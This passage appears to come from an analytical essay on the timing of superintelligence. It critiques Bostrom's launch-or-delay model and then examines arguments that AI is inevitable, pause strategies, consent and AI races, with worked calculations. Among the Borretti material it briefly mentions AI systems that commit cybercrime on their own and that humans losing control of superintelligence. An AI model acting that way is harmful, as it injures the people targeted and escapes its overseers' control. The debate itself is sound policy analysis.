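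The harm done by waiting depends on how many people die in the meantime, and Bostrom's paper contains two death rates that do not match. The first is 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of humanity. The second is the model's annual rate of 1/40, or 2.5%, which for a population of 8.2 billion would be about 205 million deaths a year, or more than 560,000 a day.

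The difference comes from turning an average into a constant rate. An average of 40 years left is consistent with 2.5% of people dying every year, starting now. In reality, far fewer die in the next few years and far more die later, when today's young people are old. This doesn't affect the choice between now and never, which depends only on the total number of years. But it matters a great deal for a short delay, because the model gives more than three times as many deaths during the wait as would really occur.

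Replacing $m_0$ with the actual death rate gives the correct threshold for a short delay:

| Yearly fall in risk | Threshold at 2.5% deaths a year | Threshold at 0.75% deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 39% |
| 10% | 19% | 6% |
| 50% | 3% | 1% |

In the model, someone who thinks the risk is 10% and that safety work will cut it by a tenth each year should launch immediately, but with the actual death rate they should wait. At a 50% risk, the best wait is 9.4 years in the model and would be about 20 years if the death rate stayed at 0.75%. That rate would rise as the people now alive grew older, so the best wait is between 9.4 and 20 years.

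The paper does not reconcile the two rates. Bostrom tries other death rates, 1 in 1,400 and 1 in 20 a year, but only for the period after AGI becomes available, and neither is close to the present rate.

Two points in his favor narrow the gap. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could also kill a large part of humanity during a delay. If such disasters added 1% a year to each person's risk of death, the 6% threshold would rise to about 14%. The correction also matters less in his later models, where people are impatient for a better life as well as a longer one. With a 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch, and risk falling by 10% a year, the correction lowers the threshold from 25% to 15.5%. At a 20% risk, that still changes the advice from launching at once to waiting about two and a half years.

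### Other routes to a longer life

The surgery comparison assumes that only this operation can save the patient. Several readers of Bostrom's post disputed that. One called the choice between superintelligence and no further progress a "terribly false dichotomy", since narrower AI tools could also speed up medicine and improve human decisions. Others mentioned aging research and cryonics, the freezing of people who have died in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

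The paper does consider medical progress without superintelligence. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to put off AGI for 50 years, because most people could expect to live that long. One commenter objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely this is, although he models the rate of safety progress in great detail. In his answers, Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. He thought that few people would choose cryonics and that longevity research had so far been slow, but he gave no probability.

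The objection has little effect on the choice between now and never. Let $\pi$ be the chance that medicine would give people now alive the same 1,400 years without superintelligence. The threshold becomes

$$(1-\pi)\left(1-\frac{40}{1400}\right)$$

which is 87% if $\pi$ is 10% and 49% if $\pi$ is 50%. For decisions about timing, though, a breakthrough wouldn't need to be nearly so dramatic. Any treatment that reduced deaths over the next 20 years would make those years of waiting cheaper. Success would also have to come from the second premise, that superintelligence would deliver its cures quickly. If new treatments took ten years to reach most patients after a launch, many of the people that the argument counts as saved would die anyway.

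### People who do not yet exist

Most of the critics reject the premise that only existing people count, but the person-affecting view behind it has serious defenders. According to *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, philosophers long considered the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit set out in 1984, to be the view's worst difficulty. The view seems to permit creating a person with a barely good life instead of a different person with a wonderful one, because the first person would otherwise never have existed and so is not made worse off. A growing number of philosophers accept that verdict, and others have devised versions of the view that avoid it. The paper raises a new objection to the view based on the same problem.

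Bostrom is better known for the opposite approach. In earlier work he argued that, from an impersonal point of view, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made human extinction less likely. When readers pressed him, he said he would not defend the person-affecting stance as correct, but that it might be part of a more complicated view and was worth working out separately.

One commenter re-ran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations, and found that even this modest concern for future people leads to a much longer wait. If the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the purely self-interested choice is to wait eight months, which gives each person 1,120 expected years. People willing to give up a tenth of that could wait 11 years and still expect 1,008. The risk would then be about 6%, compared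 with 19% if they launched after eight months.

Taking some risk can be justified even when future people are counted. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the danger of deploying AGI against the danger of other catastrophes during a delay. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take even bigger risks.

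The paper's results also depend on a premise narrower than the person-affecting one, namely that only the length and quality of existing people's lives matter. Someone can count only existing people and still give weight to their wishes about what happens after they die, including the wish that humanity should continue. Kulveit pointed out that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and do not want the world to end. Bostrom thinks that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because old people's wishes for their grandchildren favor a later launch while young people's wishes for their grandparents favor an earlier one. But his argument covers only relatives who are already alive.

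### Consent

A surgeon normally needs the patient's permission, and in *Full speed ahead!* the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, since somebody would always refuse. But he thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a step, and he doubts they would get it. He suspects, though he cites no survey, that if people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, most would think the question was crazy rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%.

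Kulveit had made a similar complaint about the surgery comparison, and Bostrom replied that one can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who ought to make it. A doctor, for example, can explain the odds and leave the decision to the patient. This is a fair defense of the calculation, but it does not answer Häggström's demand, because a surgeon has no right to operate on someone who has refused, however good the odds of survival.

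Surgery also involves only one patient, whereas superintelligence would affect everyone at once, and people differ in what they stand to gain. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have reason to want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, and argues that a policy giving priority to the worst-off would therefore tend to favor launching sooner. Under the threshold formula, if the risk falls by 10% a year, someone in their eighties with a 6% chance of dying this year should favor an immediate launch at any risk below 36%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that the model assumes after a successful launch, so launching this year would not make them safer. They should prefer at least a short delay at any risk above zero, unless life after the launch would be much better in other ways.

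Häggström's rule treats not launching as the default, but people who die during a delay have not consented to the delay either. Readers of Bostrom's post argued over this point. One compared a government that blocks AI medicine to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head, while another replied that a delayed cure is a forgone benefit, not a harm. Both seem partly right, because they are describing different actors. A company that decides not to launch is declining to offer an unproven treatment, which doesn't require the world's permission. A government that forbids the launch is stopping others from offering the treatment, and it owes a good reason to the people who might have lived longer.

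### Killing 97% so that 3% can live

Bostrom says in a footnote that the catastrophe probability could instead stand for the expected share of humanity that dies when superintelligence is launched. A commenter on his post applied this reading to a launch that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each. The average is $0.03 \times 1400 = 42$ years, compared with 40 without a launch, so the go/no-go model ranks this launch above never launching, even though almost everyone would find it monstrous.

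The commenter added that a 97% chance of killing everybody is, if anything, worse than killing 97% of people for certain. If 97% died, the survivors could have children and rebuild, but the gamble would most likely leave no survivors. So anyone who would refuse to kill 97% of people, and who gives even slight weight to future generations, should also refuse the gamble.

Bostrom replied that the model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy on the stated assumptions, not that a 97% risk is "acceptable", and that it does not account for how the years are distributed. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the numbers were the same. He noted that killing part of the population for certain leaves people with radically unequal lives, which some people think is bad in itself.

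The distinction between killing and allowing death works better for some decision-makers than for others. A regulator who leaves a developer alone allows a risk, whereas a developer who launches a system believing it has a large chance of killing everyone creates one. As the commenter pointed out, the problem also arises in the model with delay. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, launching is optimal in that model once the risk has fallen to 32%. Launching then gives each person 774 expected years, and by the same arithmetic it is equivalent to killing about a third of humanity for the benefit of the rest.

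This shows that the fourth premise, that more expected years make an option better, is a moral claim that most people reject in at least some cases. This does not refute the claim that launching could raise life expectancy.

### When a pause backfires

Bostrom's other argument against long delays is that real pauses may go wrong. A pause that came too early could make people less willing to pause later, when it would help more. Development might move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military programs. Computer hardware could keep improving during the pause, making progress dangerously sudden afterward. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require an oppressive system of control, and a temporary halt could become permanent.

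A commenter replied that most of these describe failed pauses, and that a successful one would prevent them. That is true but doesn't settle the matter, because people can choose to attempt a pause but can't guarantee that it succeeds. The attempt should be judged by its chance of success and by what happens if it fails.

The earlier example gives a rough idea of how likely a pause must be to succeed. The risk is 50%, and a successful pause of 9.4 years lowers it to 19%. A failed pause takes just as long and either leaves the risk at 50% or, if more reckless developers have taken over, raises it to 70%. The table gives the chance of success above which attempting a pause is better than launching now.

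| If the pause fails, risk at launch is | At 2.5% deaths a year | At 0.75% deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 9% |
| 70% | 63% | 45% |

Given the actual death rate, even an attempt that is unlikely to succeed is worth making if failure would only waste time. But if failure would make the launch more dangerous, the attempt needs close to even odds of success, so the most important items on Bostrom's list are those that describe ways of increasing the risk.

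He thinks some kinds of pause are much safer than others. He most favors a leading developer using up its lead on extra precautions, since this needs no new enforcement and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer but carries more of the dangers he lists, and a tightly enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent. He is also open to a limited agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to check that the biggest data centers are idle.

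In early 2026 he judged that any developer's lead was a few months. That would still be long enough to matter if he is right about the safety windfall, because in his scenarios the risk falls by about 30% over roughly the first four months after AGI becomes available.

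## Claims that a technology is inevitable

Bostrom's warnings about pauses assume that people could at least delay superintelligence if they tried. Others say that trying is pointless, because somebody will build it anyway. The word "inevitable" can express at least four different claims:

1. Somebody will build the technology some day.
2. Somebody will build it by about a given date.
3. Whoever builds it will build it in a particular form.
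4. Somebody will build it whatever we in particular do.

The claim that a technology will arrive "some day" is the easiest to support, because it sets no deadline. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, points out that almost anything will happen eventually, including human extinction, and that this lets people move from a claim about the distant future to one about the present, which is like saying, "I'm going to die someday, so why not today?" Borretti suggests the term "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years, so that speakers have to commit to a date.

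Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that somebody builds a certain technology, and a treaty would cut this to 1%. Over a thousand years, somebody is almost sure to build it with or without the treaty. But over the next ten years the chance is about 65% without the treaty and 10% with it, and the average wait rises from 10 years to 100. So it can be true both that the technology is inevitable and that the treaty would work.

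Claiming that a technology will arrive some day also leaves open what form it will take. People were probably always going to find something better than oil lamps for lighting streets, but that alone gives no reason to expect electricity rather than gas.

A confident forecast can also include a prediction of our own choices, and it is easy to mistake such a forecast for the claim that those choices make no difference. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a country will build a technology, and a 20% chance that anyone else will if it doesn't. The overall chance that the technology gets built is 96% (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2), mostly because the country itself is likely to build it. If the country decided not to, the chance would fall to 20%.

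None of the four claims establishes who should build the technology, what precautions they should take or how fast they should go. A forecast that somebody will build it by 2040 doesn't make 2030 a better date than 2039. If a technology really is inevitable, people can't prevent it forever, but they can still choose between building it now and building it later. In the surgery model, for example, waiting for the risk to fall can be better than launching at once.

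### Mechanize's argument

Technological determinism is, roughly, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society. MacIntyre (2015) splits it into an "inexorability thesis" about technological change and an "autonomy thesis", and finds both plausible but logically independent, so an argument for one does not necessarily support the other.

The founders of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate the whole economy, have made one of the boldest recent cases for determinism about AI. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley". People can put barriers in its way, but the water will still reach the valley floor. Their argument has four main steps:

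1. Each invention depends on earlier ones, so physics and existing knowledge largely fix the order in which inventions can appear.
2. Once the prerequisites for an invention exist, somebody soon makes it.
3. Nobody can permanently hold back a technology that offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages.
4. AI that fully replaces human workers offers such advantages.

For the last step, they compare vacuum cleaners with robots. A person using a vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a manufacturer could make a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They think the same applies to almost every job, and that any country that refuses to adopt AI will fall far behind the rest.

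They first dismiss a "false choice" between AI agents that replace workers and AI tools that assist them. They then offer their own choice between hastening the revolution and waiting for others to start it. This leaves out the option of slowing it down, although they later concede that delay and regulation may be possible.

### What simultaneous invention shows

Barnett and colleagues support the second step with inventions that different people made at about the same time. On February 14, 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice for an almost identical design. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminum in 1886. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937.

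These cases are good evidence that one inventor's refusal makes little difference when others are working on the same problem. If Bell had given up, people would probably have had Gray's telephone. But the cases don't show what would happen if everyone working on a problem agreed to stop, because none of these inventors tried that. The telephone's arrival also didn't determine who would own it, and the patent went to Bell.

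The examples also include only things that people did invent. They leave out devices that were possible for centuries but that nobody thought of, so they can't show how soon inventions usually follow once they become possible. Drago's *Technocalvinism* gives examples of long gaps. The ancient Greeks built a mechanical computer for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, although porters could have pushed carts.

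Complex machines and wheeled transport did eventually reach these places, which is consistent with the claim that a technology will arrive some day. But a gap of about 1,500 years seriously undermines any claim about when it will arrive.

Barnett and colleagues also point to other societies that developed similarly without contact. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, street grids, currency and bureaucracies when they met in 1519. This suggests some problems have only a few good solutions. It is weaker evidence about timing, because the two societies had developed separately for over 10,000 years and only one had ocean-going ships.

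Their AI example involves a much shorter gap. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. But Drago attributes AI's rapid progress to particular decisions that people made well before the technology was economically viable. Google published the design behind modern language models, and donors pledged a billion dollars to OpenAI without expecting a return. OpenAI later set off today's investment boom by releasing ChatGPT, although most people there did not expect it to succeed. Drago thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. "Decades" is a guess, but even a five-year difference would mean that people's choices affected the timing.

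### Bostrom's completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, proposed a more careful version of the claim, the "technological completion conjecture". Under this conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. He reasoned that general progress makes neglected projects easier. A technology that would take a vast effort today may take only a tiny one after several centuries of improvement in tools and knowledge, and by then somebody is likely to make that effort.

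Bostrom says the conjecture could be false in two ways. Some capabilities might be physically possible but too difficult to reach, however long people tried. People might also keep developing other technologies but never develop a particular one. The conjecture could also be true but irrelevant, if research stops.

Long-range predictions can be more reliable than short-range ones. Bostrom gives the example of a traveler who will certainly have reached her destination after five hours, although nobody can say where she will be after one hour. Someone could therefore be confident that superintelligence will exist eventually but have no idea whether it will exist in ten years.

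The conjecture is also about capabilities rather than particular machines. If several narrow AI systems could together cure most diseases, people might gain that capability without building a superintelligence. Bostrom adds that having a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it, and that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and the laws in force at the time.

The order matters especially for a dangerous technology. If controlling a superintelligence is possible, the same conjecture implies that people will eventually learn how. It doesn't settle whether they will learn before or after they build one, and the dispute about timing is mostly over that question.

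### How competition limits choice

Some historians of technology reply to determinists that a new technology merely opens a door and forces nobody through it. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, he agreed that technology only opens the door, but said that "military economic competition" forces people through. Many groups can ignore an invention at first, but if one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose resources to that group.

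Technological determinism is partly true, depending on the scale at which one looks at history. At a small scale, inventors quarrel over rival designs, and nothing guaranteed that the bicycle would look the way it does. Over centuries and across many societies, competition favors whatever works, so broad trends can continue even if most people involved would have preferred something else. Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* supports part of this account, arguing that governments do more to speed up the adoption of technology when competition between states is stronger, because they fear attack or coercion.

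Dafoe's mechanism is the best support for the claim that a technology will spread whatever one company or country does. But the pressure comes from competition, so it should weaken if competitors can make and enforce agreements. Kulveit objects that Mechanize overlooks this possibility. He says that humanity is not very coordinated now but could become more so, and that a civilization able to act deliberately could choose its path through possible technologies.

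The advantage also has to be real, or competitors have to believe it is. A weapon that reliably killed whoever used it would not spread for long. Borretti argues that superintelligence is like this, because people would lose control of it and would not share in the growth it produced. If Borretti is right and every competitor knows it, competition gives none of them a reason to build it. But if they wrongly expect to stay in control, they may race to build it.

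Critics often object that talk of inevitability leaves citizens unable to imagine alternatives. Dafoe responds in the 80,000 Hours interview that people who want to change history need an accurate picture of what they can change. Otherwise they may put their effort into changes that the system fully counteracts. This is good advice, but it also counts against inevitability claims, because exaggerating the obstacles misdirects effort too.

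### Substitutes and bottlenecks

Barnett and colleagues accept that governments have restrained nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal, oil and gas could do the same job. They consider nuclear weapons a better test, since nothing else is nearly as powerful and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread.

Drago replies that people can create substitutes. Solar and wind power were once far too expensive to compete with fossil fuels, but governments and investors supported them, costs fell as production grew, and they now compete on price. He wants a similar effort for AI that helps people work instead of replacing them, including powerful narrow systems and models that serve a single user. He admits that he can't guarantee such AI would be competitive. His company, Workshop Labs, is developing single-user models, so he has a commercial interest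 in the idea, as Mechanize does in automation.

The energy example weakens Mechanize's third step. If a technology is unstoppable only when it has no good substitute, and substitutes can sometimes be developed, then whether it is unstoppable depends partly on what people choose to fund. The example doesn't show that assistive AI will succeed.

Drago also calls the argument unfalsifiable. If people hold a technology back, Mechanize can say that it must not have offered a decisive advantage, and if they don't, that it did. This would be circular if historians judged the advantage only after knowing the outcome, but they could instead rate technologies by what people expected at the time, and then check whether any of the highest-rated ones were held back.

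Borretti attacks the fourth claim more directly by asking how something so centralized could be inevitable. Pushing AI forward costs hundreds of billions of dollars, few people know how to do it, and Borretti counts only two companies at the frontier. Two is probably too few, since Google DeepMind also builds frontier models, but governments could find and regulate even five or six companies far more easily than thousands of inventors in garages. If the same systems become cheap to build later, however, more people will be able to build them, so this argument better supports the claim that AI can be delayed than the claim that it can be permanently prevented.

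### Readings of history

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that people disagree about AI's future largely because they read the history of technology differently. "Transformationalists" expect AI to transform society, and "skeptics" doubt it. The strongest transformationalists, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil, think the change is certain, while Bostrom and others think it is only likely. Fisher and Severini identify three questions that divide the camps: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognizable, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological progress will speed up, stay steady or stall.

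People who expect exponential progress and their critics have both made long-range forecasts by fitting curves to past data. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil sees exponential growth throughout the history of the universe and predicts that human and artificial intelligence will merge in the mid-2040s. His critic Theodore Modis prefers S-curves, which rise quickly and then level off. In 2005 Modis used one to predict that internet use would settle at around 72%, but it is now about 92% in the United States. An exponential curve and an S-curve look much the same early on, so the data often can't show which one applies until it is too late to be useful.

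Some of the skeptics' doubts about the technology look weaker now. Borretti, who rejects inevitability, says that in five years AI went from barely stringing a sentence together to committing cybercrime on its own. Rapid progress is evidence that a more powerful system is feasible, so Bostrom's conjecture is less likely to fail on feasibility. But it isn't evidence that people must build the system. Someone can be a transformationalist about what AI could do and still think that governments could stop it.

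### Why hurry the inevitable?

Mechanize wants to speed up automation. Inevitability alone can't justify this, so the case for speed depends on whether automation would be good. Barnett and colleagues argue that full automation would be good because they expect it to bring great wealth and medical cures that could extend billions of lives. Those benefits would be a reason to hurry whether or not automation is inevitable. But if Barnett and colleagues are wrong about them, people should want to delay automation, and they concede that delay may be possible.

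The essay covers that question much more briefly. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, says the essay offers only a paragraph and a half of possibilities, without evidence. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett put the chance of wages falling below subsistence level at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Mechanize's founders think investments, charity and government support would still let most people live well. Drago doubts that governments would keep supporting people whose work they no longer needed.

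Keller is a useful critic here because Keller is also a technological determinist, who thinks the way a society produces things explains much of how people live, but denies that only the final outcome matters. Britain was always going to lose its empire, for example, but Canada and Australia gained independence slowly and peacefully, while in India millions of people had to leave their homes and hundreds of thousands died. Similarly, faster automation would give people less time to prepare. Keller accepts that delay costs lives and does not want the United States to stop AI progress on its own, but says that people who accelerate it should defend that choice, "not pretend that they're helplessly caught in the current".

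Drago thinks Mechanize undermines its argument by ending its essay with an invitation to apply for jobs, since people who really believed their cause was inevitable would have no need to recruit. This objection works against the claim that nothing anyone does can make a difference, but not against the claim that the technology will arrive some day, because a person can consistently believe that something will happen eventually and work to make it happen sooner. If Mechanize takes that second position, though, it has to admit that its work affects the date, and it shares responsibility for what happens because the technology came early.

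### Inevitability as rhetoric

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman described three arguments that opponents of reform had used since the French Revolution. The "futility thesis" is that a reform will change nothing important because deeper forces determine the outcome. Some critics of universal suffrage, for instance, said that a small elite would keep ruling however many people could vote. The "perversity thesis" is that the reform will produce the opposite of what its supporters want, and the "jeopardy thesis" is that it will endanger something valuable that people have already won.

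Mechanize's image of the stream is a futility argument, while many of the warnings about failed pauses are perversity arguments. Hirschman noticed that the two are hard to reconcile, because a reform that changes nothing can't also do great harm. Someone who says both that a pause can't stop AI and that it would let the most reckless developer win has to explain which outcome is fixed. They may mean that a pause would change who builds AI but not whether somebody builds it. This is consistent, but they are then conceding that a pause would affect something important.

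Hirschman also found that progressives made their own version of the argument by claiming that history was on their side. Mechanize uses both versions, telling opponents that resistance is useless and potential recruits that they would be joining the winning side. Recognizing the pattern doesn't refute the argument, because some reforms are futile.

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) looks for claims of inevitability in two 2024 essays, *The Intelligence Age* by OpenAI head Sam Altman and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Anthropic head Dario Amodei. Barkett concludes that both make AGI look like the next stage of history instead of the result of decisions by particular companies and investors. Altman, for example, presents an "Intelligence Age" as the successor to the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, and sums up years of research and spending as "deep learning worked".

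Some of the evidence can be read in other ways. Altman says that the path to the Intelligence Age is "paved with compute, energy, and human will", and people can withhold all three. Barkett also quotes Amodei on where humanity was already heading, "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Amodei is talking there about democracy and the rule of law, not AGI, and he says that the outcome may not be inevitable.

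A close reading like this can show how a writer presents a technology and whose decisions the writer leaves out. Barkett says the method can't show whether readers are persuaded. It also can't show whether AGI is inevitable, since people use the same language about things that really are unavoidable, such as aging. Because the study covers only two essays and makes no comparison with other industries, it is hard to tell whether this style is peculiar to AI companies or common among chief executives. Barkett suggests that the style reflects the two companies' position, and that imitation and market pressure may also contribute.

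Calling a technology inevitable can have political effects even when nobody intends to mislead. Dotson (2015) notes that scholars have long recognized an antidemocratic slant in technological determinism. People who believe that nobody can choose whether to have a technology have no reason to vote on it.

### How the claim can make itself true

Believing that a technology is inevitable can also make it more likely to be built. If investors expect AGI, they may fund it, and skilled people may go to work on it. Rivals may speed up to avoid coming second, and regulators may propose no limits because they think limits would be useless. These responses then seem to confirm the original belief. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was.

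An example shows why such a belief is hard to test. Suppose the chance that somebody builds a technology by a certain date depends on how likely investors, rivals and regulators think that is. If their belief matters a lot, the chance is 20% plus 0.7 times the probability they give it. If their belief hardly matters, the chance is 85% plus 0.05 times that probability.

| How likely people think it is | Actual chance if belief matters a lot | Actual chance if belief matters little |
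|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 85% |
| 50% | 55% | 87.5% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% |

When everyone is certain that both technologies will appear, each has a 90% chance, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching whether they appear. Yet only one of them would probably appear if people stopped expecting it. If people put the chance of the belief-driven technology at 67%, their forecast is exactly right, and 47 of those percentage points come from their own expectations.

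A claim that a technology is inevitable can be an accurate forecast of what people will do and still be wrong about what they could do. The prediction that "somebody will build it" may be true only as long as people believe it, unlike the prediction of an eclipse, which doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs.

Neither Fisher and Severini nor Barkett measures how strong this effect is for AI. Many investors may be funding AI because they expect profits, without any view about whether it is inevitable. A company that was sure others would build AGI could save its money and buy the finished product. To have a reason to build AGI itself, it must also believe there is a large reward for being first or a large penalty for being late.

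Predicting a danger can also give people a reason to prevent it, if they think it can be stopped. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement by leading researchers and executives warning that AI could cause human extinction. Less than two weeks later, as Fisher and Severini recount, the UN secretary-general cited such warnings and proposed steps toward global governance of AI. People have no such reason to act if they think nobody can stop the danger. Borretti complains that many AI safety researchers believe this about superintelligence, so they look for ways to make it safe and never consider preventing it.

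In *Import AI 458*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that some future progress is "already locked in" because companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing facilities (Clark, 2026). He has a point, since finished data centers remain even if their investors lose confidence. But their owners can still decide what to run on them, and governments can restrict the largest training runs. The spending makes some progress likely over the next few years, but it doesn't determine what people build after that.

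How much a change of mind affects a technology's chances depends on whose mind changes. One investor who stops believing in AGI will hardly affect its chances, and might reasonably treat it as inevitable when deciding what to do with their own money. But if the governments of the main AI powers announced limits that developers expected them to enforce, they would change everyone's expectations at once.

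## "If we do not build it, someone else will"

A government can change what everyone expects, but a single developer may see no way to do so. Its leaders can sincerely say they would stop if everyone else did, but have to keep going until then. This is a race argument, which holds that one should build a dangerous technology because a rival will otherwise build it first. People made this argument for building the atomic and hydrogen bombs. In AI, the rivals they cite are competing companies and, most of all, China.

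The argument has four premises:

1. A rival will build the technology whatever we do.
2. Our restraint will not change how the rival behaves.
3. A win for the rival would be worse than the extra danger that racing creates.
4. We would build the technology more safely than the rival would.

American officials usually stress how bad it would be to lose the AI race. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote Vice President Vance's fear that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

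AI companies are more likely to emphasize how careful they are. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he helped found Anthropic believing that a careful company could make the whole industry safer. He says that when new employees chose Anthropic for a safety practice and told the companies they had turned down, those companies usually became more interested in the practice.

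Even if a rival is certain to build the technology, it may build it later if we hold back. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and disclosed little about how it worked. But competitors learned from the release that the approach succeeded, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had a reasoning model of its own. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader that speeds up often speeds up its rivals too. They accept that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips, but those leads depend on factories and practical know-how that are hard to copy.

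### The weapons scientist

People also use the argument to excuse something they admit is harmful. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this use in his essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975; Polish translation in *Etyka*, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses.

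Glover points out that if this excuse works, it is hard to think of a wrong it wouldn't cover, since somebody will always be willing to work as a contract killer or a torturer. But he thinks the excuse is hard to refute if you judge actions by their consequences, as he does. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the essay, attributes to him the view that an action isn't wrong if it makes no difference.

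Asking "What if everyone did that?" doesn't help much. The scientist can describe his action as taking the job when an equally able person would otherwise take it, and if everyone did only that, the amount of weapons research would stay the same. Ignoring how others will respond can also be disastrous. A state that disarms because it would be good if every state disarmed may be the only one to do so, and its enemies may destroy it.

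Glover himself replies that the scientist has probably overlooked some consequences. If he refuses the job, he can look for more useful work, which the person who takes his place might not have done. His refusal may also influence colleagues, whereas the applicant rejected if he had taken the job would only have complained about the job market. He can also campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Some of these effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these "spirals". When people sell a currency, others lose confidence in it and sell too. A boycott of weapons research could grow in the same way.

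These effects aren't always decisive. Glover imagines a scientist who has no influence, a large family to support and almost no chance of other work, and allows that this scientist might be right to take the job. A leading AI company is in nearly the opposite position, because competitors study everything it releases and its refusal to build something would be international news. Amodei's case for Anthropic depends on this kind of influence. But a company that can make its rivals more careful can probably also speed them up, and Amodei accepts that being ahead "accelerates the field".

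People can also confuse "someone would replace me" with "my share is too small to matter". Glover describes a hundred bandits who each want to steal a villager's lunch of a hundred beans. To ease their consciences, each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, but they all go hungry. Glover argues that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which amounts to one whole lunch. Likewise, if ten companies each shorten the time available for safety research by a month, each is responsible for a month. A company could avoid that responsibility only by showing that the others would have shortened the time by the same total without it.

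Some people would refuse the job whatever the consequences. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that a lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover worries that people who follow it avoid doing wrong themselves while others suffer for it. He discusses Bernard Williams's story in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but will free the rest if a traveler shoots one. Glover thinks the traveler should agree. But the traveler knows that nineteen people will live, whereas a company that joins an AI race to make it safer has to guess whether it will succeed.

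### When racing is forced

Whether a side should race depends on what it expects from each combination of choices. Suppose two sides each decide to race or to go slowly. Winning is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth 0 to both sides, and losing is worth something in between. If both make the same choice, each has an equal chance of winning. If only one races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe.

The table gives three sets of beliefs about this situation, named after the games they produce.

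| Belief | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma | Slowing always best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of losing to the rival | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Catastrophe risk if both go slowly | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Catastrophe risk if one races | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Catastrophe risk if both race | 40% | 50% | 60% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two slow sides each have a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe and then an even chance of winning or losing:

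$$0.9\times(0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0.3)=0.585$$

The same method gives the other values.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma | Slowing always best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 0.585 each | 0.72 each | 0.72 each |
| One side races alone | 0.70 for the racer, 0.21 for its rival | 0.60 for the racer, 0.36 for its rival | 0.60 for the racer, 0.36 for its rival |
| Both race | 0.39 each | 0.40 each | 0.32 each |

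**In the prisoner's dilemma**, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing raises a side's value from 0.585 to 0.70 against a slow rival, and from 0.21 to 0.39 against a racing one. So both race and get 0.39, although both would get 0.585 if they both went slowly. If a side cannot influence its rival, the race argument is correct here. But both sides would gain from an enforceable agreement.

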